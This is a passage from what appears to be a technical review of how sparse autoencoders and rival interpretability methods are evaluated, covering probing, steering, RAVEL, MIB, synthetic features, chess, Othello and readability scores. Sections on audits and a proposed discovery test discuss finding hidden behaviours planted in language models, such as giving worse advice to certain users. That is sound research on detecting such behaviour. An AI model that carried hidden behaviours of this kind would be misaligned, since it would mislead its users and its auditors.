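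The baselines show less than one might hope. In sparse probing, classifiers that used a few individual entries of the residual stream scored 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and every SAE did significantly better. But those entries are a weak opponent, because the residual stream has no special axes. Suppose a concept has strength c, something unrelated has strength n, and the activation is

c × (0.6, 0.8) + n × (0.8, −0.6)

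The first entry, 0.6c + 0.8n, mixes the two. A probe that weights the two entries by 0.6 and 0.8 outputs exactly c. An SAE that beats single entries has gathered a concept into a few numbers, which helps a person who wants to read them, but this result doesn't show that the SAE helps someone who only wants to detect the concept and can use the whole activation.

ICA does better on this test, with results competitive with those of public SAEs. On RAVEL, a supervised method based on distributed alignment search scored 0.87, which the benchmark uses as an estimate of the best achievable result. PCA, used as a baseline throughout, reconstructs activations perfectly but needs about as many components as the model has dimensions. *SAEBench* notes that baselines beat SAEs on several of its tasks.

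### Choosing better latents

Several researchers have since argued that AxBench steered with the wrong latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that promote it in the output. Few latents do both, and latents are usually described using the texts that activate them, so the descriptions are a poor guide to which latents will steer well.

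To find the useful latents, Arad and colleagues gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and amplified one latent at a time. A latent got a high output score if amplifying it made the model much more likely to produce the words its direction appears to promote. They then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with output scores above a threshold.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
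|---|---|---|
| SAE in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE in the new test, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE in the new test, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filter clearly helped at layer 20, but at layer 31 most of the improvement was present before filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that the improvement before filtering may come from a different sample of instructions or from inconsistency in the language model that rates the answers. If so, ReFT-r1 might also have scored higher in the new test, but they compared their SAEs with its old score. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent the filter rejected, while the average for ReFT-r1 covers all the concepts.

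Other work also suggests that steering depends on how latents are selected. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, improved steering in three models by selecting latents with a measure of token confidence, with the largest gain in the smallest model. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that some random subsets of the top-ranked latents steered better than the highest-ranked set, so the usual rankings could be improved.

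Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics, and measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag. After discarding rare tags and latents that had little effect on the output, they steered Gemma 2 9B with the 50 best latent-tag pairs. On several forums the SAEs did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still worse than prompting. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, probably because they were simpler, so not all of the SAEs' gain came from better matching. But on the rating for the concept alone, the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed.

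These results show that SAEs contain many directions that steer well once somebody knows what they do. The results don't show that an SAE will have a good direction for a concept chosen in advance, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the concepts that best matched a latent. Their method also needs labelled data, which a researcher could use to compute a difference-in-means direction without training an SAE.

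### Better SAEs

A better dictionary might help more than a better choice of latents. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs and found that newer ones tended to do slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) tried a larger change. Their SAE transforms the activation with a learned linear map, then uses the same unit-length direction both to detect a feature and to reconstruct it, so a latent can't be selected just because it has a large encoder weight or bias. In some experiments they also removed the directions with the least average effect on the model's final layer, keeping 1,536 of 2,304.

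On Gemma 2 2B, the new SAEs beat the other SAEs of the same size in SAEBench's sparse probing test at both layers. On the 113 datasets, the improvement was marginal. Noroozi and colleagues write that improved SAEs, including their own, overcome the objections of the 2025 probing study. Their experiments don't support this, because their baseline used only a few entries of the activation, while the earlier study's strongest objection was that ordinary classifiers using the whole activation do better than SAE probes.

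### Evidence from audits

If SAEs are mainly tools for discovery, the fairest test of them is a search for something hidden. The most direct comparison so far is the audit of Haiku 3.5, in which natural-language autoencoders helped the agents but SAEs did not reliably help.

In other studies, researchers used neurons and activation oracles to uncover planted behaviours and withheld information. Each study tested a tool that its authors had developed or were promoting, and the hidden behaviours and available information differed between studies. The results show that several tools can uncover hidden behaviours or information, but they can't be used to rank the tools.

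### Whether the distinction settles the dispute

SAEs can be useful even when linear probes outperform them at detecting known concepts, because SAEs can reveal concepts that a researcher hasn't thought of. Probing and prompting both require the researcher to know what to look for. Unsupervised methods and probes also work well in sequence. A researcher can find a concept with an unsupervised method, label examples of it, and train a probe to detect it.

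But it settles only the dispute between SAEs and supervised methods, because neurons, ICA, transcoders and natural-language autoencoders also return concepts nobody specified. Peng and colleagues compare SAEs with topic models and prompting, not with these methods. For auditing, the Haiku 3.5 result suggests that an SAE may not be the best choice.

Checking discoveries by labelling the data, as Peng and colleagues recommend, can show that a proposed concept is wrong, but it can't reveal a concept that the dictionary lacks. This is a serious gap for SAEs, because most of those that Korznikov and colleagues tested on planted features missed nearly all the rare ones. Missing concepts may not matter to a social scientist who wants a few promising hypotheses, but they matter a great deal to an auditor, who may be looking for one rare behaviour.

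### A fair test of discovery

A fair test would score the concepts, stated in words, rather than the features. Directions, blocks of directions, neurons and sentences are hard to compare, but an investigator can turn any of them into a claim such as "the model gives worse advice to users who mention a rival company". Other people can then check the claim on new prompts without knowing which tool produced it.

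The organisers would train several models with different kinds of hidden behaviours, some common and some rare. People would choose the behaviours without consulting any method's features, since a list drawn from SAE latents, like the one in AxBench, could favour or handicap SAEs. Each investigator would get one tool, the same texts and the same total budget, including the compute for training the tool. One group would work without access to activations, relying on prompting and searching documents. Either every group or none would have the original model for comparison. Several investigators would test each tool, using several random seeds if the tool involves training.

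The score would need to cover both missed behaviours and false claims. If a model has 20 hidden behaviours and an investigator makes 30 claims, 12 of which correctly identify a different behaviour each, the investigator has found 60% of the behaviours, but only 40% of the claims are right. Some models should have nothing planted in them, to show how often each tool leads people to report a behaviour that isn't there.

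Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, because fine-tuning can leave an unusually clear trace. A second part of the test could therefore use real outcomes, such as which headlines people click on or which answers raters prefer. Investigators would propose concepts from one half of the data. The organisers would then label the other half for those concepts and measure how well the labels predict the outcome. Nobody would know all the correct answers, so this part could compare the tools but not show how many concepts they all missed.

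## Tests on tasks with known internal mechanisms

A search for unknown concepts is hard to score because nobody has a complete list of what a language model represents. Researchers can instead test methods in settings where they already know at least part of the answer. This knowledge comes from four kinds of sources, each with its own limits.

| Source | What researchers know | What they can't assume |
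|---|---|---|
| Artificial activations | Every feature and when it is present | That real activations have the same structure |
| Networks built or trained to run a chosen algorithm | Each step and where it happens | That ordinary training produces such tidy steps |
| Games and formal languages | The state of the game or expression at every point | That the network tracks this state and uses it |
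| Well-studied behaviour of language models | An explanation that earlier experiments support | That the explanation is complete |

### Planted features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, planted 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. Each artificial activation is

x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

where dᵢ is a planted direction, cᵢ is its strength (usually zero) and b is a constant vector. About 34 features are present at a time. To imitate language, the researchers made some features far more common than others and arranged 10,880 of them in trees. A feature in a tree can appear only with its parent, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and features with the same parent never appear together.

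They trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents each, because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. One score pairs each latent with a different planted direction and averages the cosine similarities. A latent that points along its planted direction contributes 1, while one halfway between two perpendicular planted directions contributes 0.71. Another score treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and measures F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent activates.

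No type of SAE had a perfect score. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. SAEs that choose latents by matching pursuit reconstructed the activations well, but partly by fitting the interference between overlapping features instead of learning the planted features. K-SVD and ITDA, which also use matching pursuit, may have the same problem.

The ranking of methods depends on the features that researchers plant in the data. Matryoshka SAEs found almost none of the features in the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, which had more than four times as many features present per dimension as SynthSAEBench. SynthSAEBench also arranges features in trees, which suits the hierarchy that Matryoshka SAEs learn.

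Artificial data can also test the benchmarks themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, deliberately damaged SAEs with random weights or a shuffled decoder, and a perfect SAE that returns the planted directions and strengths. A reliable benchmark should rank the perfect SAE first and the damaged ones last.

### Networks that run a chosen algorithm

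Tests with planted features show whether a method finds the right directions, but they contain no computation to explain. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, provides one by turning a short program into the weights of a transformer. Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so InterpBench, from 2024, trains networks to carry out chosen steps in chosen parts.

For *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a network of this kind to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They then tested methods that score the connections between a network's parts, measuring the probability that a connection in the known circuit outscores one outside it.

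The best method, based on integrated gradients, scored 0.81. Swapping the signal on each connection in turn measures that connection's effect exactly, but this method scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of random scores. Yet it produced the circuits that best matched GPT-2's behaviour on the task, so a method can reproduce behaviour well in one network and still pick the wrong connections in another. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples, because it is slow, and that testing connections one at a time can miss their joint effects.

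That test compared ways of finding circuits rather than features. The evidence on features from constructed networks is scattered and mostly concerns methods that describe a computation. Parameter decomposition recovered the mechanisms of several toy models, but a transcoder for a layer that takes absolute values produced a latent that the layer does not use.

### Chess and Othello

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small transformers trained only on lists of moves, one for chess and one for Othello. Linear probes can still read the position of almost every piece from the networks' activations, so an SAE ought to find concepts such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these concepts (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and Othello has 128.

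The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them on coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage is the average, across concepts, of the highest F1 score that any single latent achieves for each concept. For board reconstruction, they identified the latents with at least 95% precision for each concept, then predicted that the concept was present whenever any of those latents was active.

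Suppose one latent is active on half of the positions with a knight on f3, another is active on the other half, and neither is active elsewhere. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so coverage for this concept is 0.67. Together they detect every such knight, so reconstruction is perfect.

| Measure | SAE on an untrained network | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
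| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The best SAEs therefore captured most of the board, but they usually split the information about one square across several latents. The poor results on untrained networks show that the SAEs were finding something the networks had learned. The measures also detected differences that the usual ones missed. For example, SAEs with 8,192 latents recovered the board better than SAEs with 4,096, although they looked no better on sparsity or on their effect on the network's predictions.

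*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) compared SAEs with transcoders on a six-layer network that plays Othello on a smaller board. The SAEs and transcoders had the same design and training, and replacing any one layer's activations with their output hardly changed how often the network's top predictions were legal moves. Zhang fitted a decision tree to each latent, using about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game, and counted the latents that their trees predicted with an F1 above 0.99.

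| Layer | Transcoder latents | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| First | 58.1% | 35.8% |
| Second | 16.7% | 28.2% |
| Third | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Fourth | 4.9% | 15.4% |
| Fifth | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| Sixth | 1.8% | 6.8% |

Transcoders led only in the first layer. The two methods explain different things, so this doesn't make SAEs the better method. The residual stream still carries simple facts from earlier layers, such as whether anyone has played on a given square, and these count toward the SAE's score when it finds them again. A transcoder covers only what one MLP adds, which seems to be more complicated in later layers.

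Zhang also edited latents and reports that the network's predictions changed accordingly, but all six experiments used the same game. The low scores in later layers are also hard to interpret. Between 13% and 20% of latents had no adequate description among the 700 facts, so the list may be missing concepts that the network uses. Knowing the rules of Othello also doesn't establish how a network plays it, and other researchers have argued that Othello networks rely on many local rules instead of a single model of the board.

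### Formal languages

A latent can also match a known variable perfectly without affecting what the network does. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and simple English sentences. In the arithmetic language, an operator comes before its operands, so the network has to track how many more expressions must follow.

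The researchers found a latent that is active exactly when one more expression is needed. If the network used this latent to count, forcing it on or off should make the network stop early or carry on too long. They set the latent to its largest value, to zero and to the negative of its largest value. In their four examples, which needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, the network wrote the correct number of expressions every time. Changing a latent for adjectives also had no visible effect on the English sentences.

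These experiments changed one latent at a time, so the network may have used the same information from the other latents. Even so, a researcher who relied on the match alone would have identified the wrong part as the counter. Menon and colleagues conclude that SAE training should directly reward effects on the output. In a preliminary test, their version of such training often produced latents with the expected effects.

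The results also depended heavily on the training settings. When reconstructions from TopK SAEs without normalisation replaced the network's activations, the network wrote valid arithmetic expressions 99.88% of the time. When both the inputs and the reconstructions were normalised, the figure was zero. SAEs with an L1 penalty did worse in most settings and consistently failed to produce interpretable latents.

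### Indirect object identification

Completing the sentence about Mary and John is called indirect object identification. Earlier work traced how GPT-2 small does this and found four attention heads that lower the score of the repeated name, John. These heads carry information about both the name and its position.

In 2024, Makelov, Lange and Nanda used a task's known internal mechanism to build dictionaries from labels for the names in the prompt and their order. SAEs found interpretable features for the same task, but these were less effective for controlling the model than the labelled dictionaries.

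MIB tests whether a method can separate the name from its position in the outputs of the four heads. It predicts how strongly the model should prefer Mary after each swap and measures the squared error. For the name, the error was 2.08 with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation that makes swaps work as expected. It was 2.33 with PCA, 2.35 with selected entries of the activations, and 2.82 with swaps of whole heads. For the position, DAS, PCA and selected entries were almost equal, at 2.20 to 2.24. MIB did not test SAEs on this task.

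The accepted explanation of a real model's behaviour can be incomplete. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the outputs of GPT-2's attention layers. They found latents that act as intermediate steps in this circuit, and used them to fill a gap in the earlier account. A benchmark that treated that account as complete could have penalised a method for finding a real part of the mechanism that the account left out.

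### Changing one fact about a city

Another test uses the facts a model has stored about a single entity, such as the country, continent and language of Paris. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can change one of these facts without changing the others. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

Suppose a method proposes a feature for the continent. The researchers run the model on a sentence about Tokyo, copy the feature's value, and insert it while the model reads "Paris is in the continent of". The answer should change from Europe to Asia. They make the same swap in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should remain French. The score combines both results:

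score = ½ × (share of target facts changed correctly + share of other facts left unchanged)

If a swap changes the continent in 80% of cases and leaves other facts unchanged in 60%, the score is 70%. Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on entities they had not used in training and, separately, on new wordings.

| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
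| PCA | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Selected entries of the activation | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS, also trained to preserve other facts | 60.1% | 65.6% |

A swap that did nothing would score 50%, because it would change no target facts and preserve all the others. PCA and the SAE therefore did worse than making no edit, and only the two versions of DAS did clearly better on both tests.

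Some of the SAE's disadvantage came from the set-up. The researchers trained it on only 100,000 sentences for each type of entity, and any reconstruction error counted against it. They also chose the SAE latents and PCA components with a classifier, which finds features that predict a fact, whether or not the model uses them. DAS and the method for selecting entries instead learned directly from the effects of swaps.

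The model itself may also make a perfect score impossible for any method. All five supervised methods in the experiment had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. Ordinary DAS also found a continent feature that changed the time zone 62% of the time. Training DAS to preserve other facts largely fixed that problem but not the two difficult pairs, which suggests that the model stores the facts in each pair together.

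### Carrying the one

MIB removes one unfair part of this comparison by selecting entries, PCA components and SAE latents in the same way. For each candidate feature it learns a number s between 0 and 1 and computes

new value = (1 − s) × base value + s × source value

Training adjusts s to produce the expected answers, and by the end each feature is either swapped or left alone.

One item tests whether a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one when the last digits add up to ten or more. The base input is 17 + 25 and the source input is 30 + 47.

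1. In the base, 7 + 5 = 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. In the source, 0 + 7 = 7, so the carry is 0 and the answer is 77.
3. With the source's carry, the base's tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The last digit is still 2, so the expected answer is 32.
4. The researchers run the language model on both inputs, convert the two activations into features, copy the proposed carry feature from the source to the base, and convert the result back into an activation.
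5. The model continues from the changed activation. The item scores 1 if the answer is 32 and 0 otherwise.

A wrong answer of 42 would mean that the feature had no effect, and one of 77 would mean that it held the whole answer rather than the carry. The final score is the percentage of pairs for which the model gives the expected answer.

Another variable is the position of the correct option in multiple-choice science questions. The hypothesis in MIB is that a model first finds this position and then looks up its letter. If so, replacing the base question's position with the source question's should make the model give the letter at that position in the base question. The benchmark also includes RAVEL's questions about cities.

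The table gives the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over its layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Features swapped | Answer position | Carry | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Selected entries | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| PCA components | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
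| SAE latents | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Whole activation | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

DAS scored highest on all five variables, and SAE latents did no better than selected entries on any of them. For the three facts about cities, doing nothing would again score about 50%, so an SAE's average of 50% for the country is no improvement. For the carry, doing nothing would score about 25%.

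None of the methods gave strong evidence of a carry. Mueller and colleagues describe Llama's results as only faint signs of success, and Gemma 2 2B's as no better than chance. The models may add in some other way, or they may store the carry in a form that these features can't isolate. The benchmark specifies what the carry should be if a model uses one, but doesn't establish that the model does, so a low score could be due to either the method or the hypothesis.

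MIB concludes that SAE features are no better than "neurons", a term it uses for any entry of an activation vector. For these variables, the entries came from the residual stream, so the result doesn't apply to MLP neurons, which Arora and colleagues used to build small circuits for subject-verb agreement.

Residual-stream entries did well in MIB even though the residual stream has no special axes and SAEs easily beat such entries in SAEBench's probing test. The likely reason is that SAEBench allowed only a few entries, while MIB allows as many as needed. A large set of entries can isolate a concept even if no single entry represents it, so this result doesn't mean the entries are easier for a person to interpret.

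### The advantage of knowing the variable

DAS has an advantage in these tests because its training objective is almost the same as the score. It is trained on pairs such as 17 + 25 and 30 + 47, where replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should give 32, and its directions are adjusted until swaps produce the expected answers. The SAE's directions are learned from general text, and the test can only use a selection of them. If the SAE has split the carry over many latents, or mixed it with something else, no selection will isolate it.

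The comparison is still useful. The gap between DAS and the SAE shows how much better a linear feature can do, and Mueller and colleagues treat the DAS score as a standard for methods that receive no labels. The gap between the SAE and the selected entries reveals more about SAEs, because both had the same supervision and differed only in the features they offered. But neither gap measures how well an SAE would help someone who had not thought of the variable.

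More powerful supervision can raise the score without improving the explanation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on MIB. The only team to enter this part of the competition added nonlinear functions to DAS during training. On Llama, the simpler of its two methods raised ordinary DAS's average score from 75 to 84 for the continent and from 58 to 70 for the country, but lowered it from 54 to 53 for the carry.

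Arad and colleagues warn that such a method may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model. Sutter and colleagues had already shown that a flexible enough function can align almost any algorithm with a network. These particular methods failed on the carry, which suggests that they can't fit just any variable, but this doesn't show that the gains on cities came from the model. Testing the methods on an untrained copy of Llama would be a useful control.

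### From small networks to large ones

SAEs did worse than linear probes on chess and Othello, and on the 113 language datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same weakness on artificial activations, and also reproduced several other patterns known from language models, such as Matryoshka SAEs learning good features but reconstructing activations poorly. This agreement across very different settings supports using small tests to compare designs, though reproducing known patterns is weaker evidence than predicting new ones.

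Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE is unlikely to work on a language model if it fails on artificial data where every concept really is a direction. This is reasonable unless the data is harder in some other way, as it may well be when activations are very crowded. Success on artificial data may be weaker evidence about language models, because real activations can contain curved features, a few enormous entries and other structure that the artificial data leaves out.

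Failures are also harder to explain in larger models. Zhang could replace a layer of the Othello network with almost no loss, and could therefore attribute uninterpretable latents to the network's own representations or to the list of facts. SAEs and transcoders for large language models always lose something, so a researcher who can't find a concept doesn't know whether the model lacks it or the method missed it. The tests on real behaviour avoid part of this problem because they use language models directly, but the largest model in RAVEL and MIB has 8 billion parameters, and the variables are simple enough to write down in advance.

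### Methods without comparable tests

The published results for RAVEL and MIB don't include ICA, semi-NMF, block-sparse featurizers, transcoders, crosscoders or any method that produces text. Some of these methods have passed other tests with known answers. Block-sparse featurizers recovered planted curved features, and a transcoder matched the neurons of a specially trained sparse network better than an SAE did. But those tests used different data and scores, so they can't show how the methods compare with DAS or with each other.

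Some of the gaps in the results are due to the benchmarks' format. To be tested on MIB, a method must convert activations into features and features back into activations. ICA does both, so researchers could test it with little extra work. A transcoder uses its features to predict an MLP's output rather than to reconstruct the activation it read, so a fair test would have to swap features inside the layer. An activation oracle only answers questions about activations and can't convert its answers back into activations.

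Researchers can test a natural-language autoencoder's description by editing it and applying the edit to the model's activation, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with a rhyming couplet. If the description for 17 + 25 mentioned carrying a one, a researcher could change it to say that there is nothing to carry. If the model then answered 32 instead of 42, that would be evidence that the original statement about the carry was true of the model, which accurate reconstruction alone can't show.

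## Comparing faithfulness and interpretability

Tests with known answers cover only a few variables, such as a carried digit or the country a city is in. For everything else a model represents, researchers rely on general scores for faithfulness and interpretability, and either kind of score can be high for the wrong reason.

### How much of the model survives

The simplest measure compares each reconstruction x̂ with the activation x:

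variance explained = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at a mean squared distance of 10 from x̄ and the reconstructions miss them by 2, the method explains 1 − 2/10 = 80% of the variance. This treats every direction as equally important, although the model may use some directions much more than others.

Substitution tests avoid that problem by running the rest of the model on the reconstruction. *SAEBench* uses

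loss recovered = (L_SAE − L_zero) / (L_model − L_zero)

where L_model is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero is its loss with the activation set to zero. With losses of 2.5, 2.8 and 10, the score is (2.8 − 10)/(2.5 − 10) = 0.96. That sounds nearly perfect, but a rise of 0.3 cuts the model's typical probability for the correct next token by about a quarter. The score is high mainly because zeroing a whole activation does so much damage.

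An SAE can also be trained directly on substitution. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 small to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. For the same rise in loss, their SAE needed 27.5 active latents per token, while an ordinary one needed 69.4. But the activations in later layers then differed much more from the originals, so the model may have reached similar predictions through different computations. Adding a penalty for errors in later layers largely removed this difference, and the SAE still needed only 36.8 latents. A good substitution score alone therefore doesn't show that the model is computing its answer in the usual way.

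Circuits have a similar pair of scores. Faithfulness, which Arora and colleagues used for neurons, is the share of a behaviour that survives when only the circuit is working. Completeness applies the same formula to the model without the circuit:

completeness = (model without circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

If the preference for the right verb is 5 units in the full model, 1 with an empty circuit and 1.4 with the circuit removed, completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1. Despite the name, a low value is good, because it means little of the behaviour remains outside the circuit.

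A circuit can be faithful without being complete. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to produce the right verb. A circuit containing only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but removing it changes nothing, so its completeness score, which is the faithfulness of the network without the circuit, is also 1 (lower is better). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and argues that it makes explanations too easy to find, because several incompatible circuits can each account for the same behaviour.

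### A guarantee that covers new text

A substitution test measures loss on one sample of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derived an upper limit on a model's expected loss on new text that depends on how well an SAE preserves its predictions. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, it is

limit = loss with the SAE + reconstruction gap + Δ × η

The SAE may use only a pool of latents that were active on an earlier sample. The average loss with this restricted SAE is at most the original model's loss plus the reconstruction gap plus ηΔ. The reconstruction gap is the average difference in loss with and without the full SAE, η is the share of inputs that need a latent outside the pool, and Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses. With an original loss of 5 bits, a gap of 0.5 bits, η = 0.02 and Δ = 19 bits, the limit is 5 + 0.5 +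 0.38, or about 5.9 bits.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a limit as informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing evenly among all tokens, which is 15.6 bits for GPT-2. SAEs for GPT-2 small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B all met this standard, but the standard is low. An SAE that doubled a model's loss from 4.5 to 9 bits could also meet it, since 9 + 4.5 + 0.38 is about 13.9.

The method is more useful for comparing layers. In Llama 3 8B, later layers had lower limits because the SAEs reconstructed them better and the rest of the model amplified the errors less. In GPT-2 small, the choice of layer mattered much less. The limit concerns only predictions, so a low limit doesn't mean anyone can understand the latents.

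### Measuring compactness in bits

L0 counts active features, so a code of (3, 0, 1, 0) has an L0 of 2, but it doesn't measure the size of the dictionary. *SAEBench* points out that an SAE of unlimited size could use a separate latent for every activation, which would give perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1 but no insight into the model.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, instead count the bits needed to write the code down:

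description length ≈ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Here D is the number of dictionary entries, log₂ D is the number of bits needed to identify an active one, and B is the number of bits for its strength. For a GPT-2 SAE with 65 of 25,000 latents active and B = 7, the result is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Storing all 768 values of the activation at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

A dictionary with one entry for every possible 128-token text has an L0 of 1, but identifying the entry takes 128 × 15.6, or about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993 bits, which comes from multiplying B and log₂ D instead of adding them.) The SAE's code is the shortest of the three, but it is the only one that loses information, since it explains 93% of the variance.

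Description length can also show when feature splitting is worthwhile. Suppose two concepts each occur on 10% of tokens, and an SAE replaces their two latents with three, one for each concept alone and one for both together. This always lowers L0. If the concepts are independent, L0 falls from 0.20 to 0.19, but the number of bits needed to record which latents are active rises from 0.938 to 0.954. If the concepts occur together on 8% of tokens, the three latents take 0.685 bits, compared with 0.938 for the original two.

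On images of handwritten digits, the SAE with the shortest code had latents for pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits, and denser ones had latents for small fragments. This example is encouraging, but the formula for code length doesn't measure meaning, so an SAE with a short code could still have latents that nobody understands.

### Scoring how readable a feature is

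| Test | What the judge does | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decides whether a passage activates the feature | 50% |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the highlighted words are the ones that activate it | 50% |
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on each token | Correlation of 0 |
| Intruder test | Finds the one passage in five that doesn't activate it | 20% |
| Ranking | Puts three passages in order of activation | 17% |

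In detection, fuzzing and simulation, the judge works from a written description, so a low score can mean that the feature is unclear or that the description is poor. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, removed the description and used an intruder test on 56 SAE latents from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. People found the intruder 65% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on about one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the latents much as people did, with a correlation of 0.85.

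The researchers themselves took this test. An intruder test also measures whether someone can recognise a pattern, which is easier than stating it. An investigator has to state the pattern to predict how a feature will behave on unfamiliar text.

Human ratings are the most direct evidence of interpretability, and in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) crowdworkers rated SAE features as more interpretable than neurons. But a rating depends on which examples people see. Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders and SAEs blind, but looked only at the texts that activated each latent most strongly. A latent that is clear on those texts may be confusing on others.

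Detection scores also depend on the choice of passages. Many tests use equal numbers of passages that do and don't activate the latent. Suppose a judge classifies 90% of each kind correctly, and the latent is active in one in 1,000 ordinary passages. In 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would flag about 101, and only about one of those would activate the latent.

Random passages cause the opposite problem. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles. A random sample would probably mention neither, so a description that named only Socrates would get a perfect score. Outliers can also spoil tests of activation strength. If the largest activation is 100 and the rest lie between 1 and 9, a test that sorts them into ten bins of equal width puts all the rest in one bin.

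Zhang and Wang's alternative is the ranking test in the table, which uses one passage each of low, medium and high activation. They checked it on 80 artificial features by comparing each correct description with one that swapped the causes of high and medium activation. The ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. A test with binned strengths did so for 67, and yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22.

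### Prominent latents are slightly harder to read

An average score gives every latent equal weight, although some contribute far more to a typical code. Zhang and Wang measured each latent's contribution by its dominance, which is its share of the total activation on a token. If three latents have activations of 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on the ranking test, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap was nearly 6 points for BatchTopK SAEs, which select the strongest latents across a batch of tokens, but it was not significant for gated or JumpReLU SAEs. Dominant latents also had about 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent. In an SAE for Pythia 160M, one latent responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose", yet adding either latent's direction had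 much the same effect on the model's predictions.

Zhang and Wang call this hidden polysemanticity, because an SAE can seem interpretable on average while its most prominent latents are hard to interpret. But a difference of 2.3 points is small, and a large activation doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the output. The duplicates may matter more in practice, because someone tracing a circuit could treat two latents as different causes when they do the same thing in different contexts.

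### Readable features in random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a score that measures learned concepts should be low for it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The two sets of SAEs had similar fuzzing scores in many cases. When they gave a trained model fresh random noise for every token, the scores fell almost to chance.

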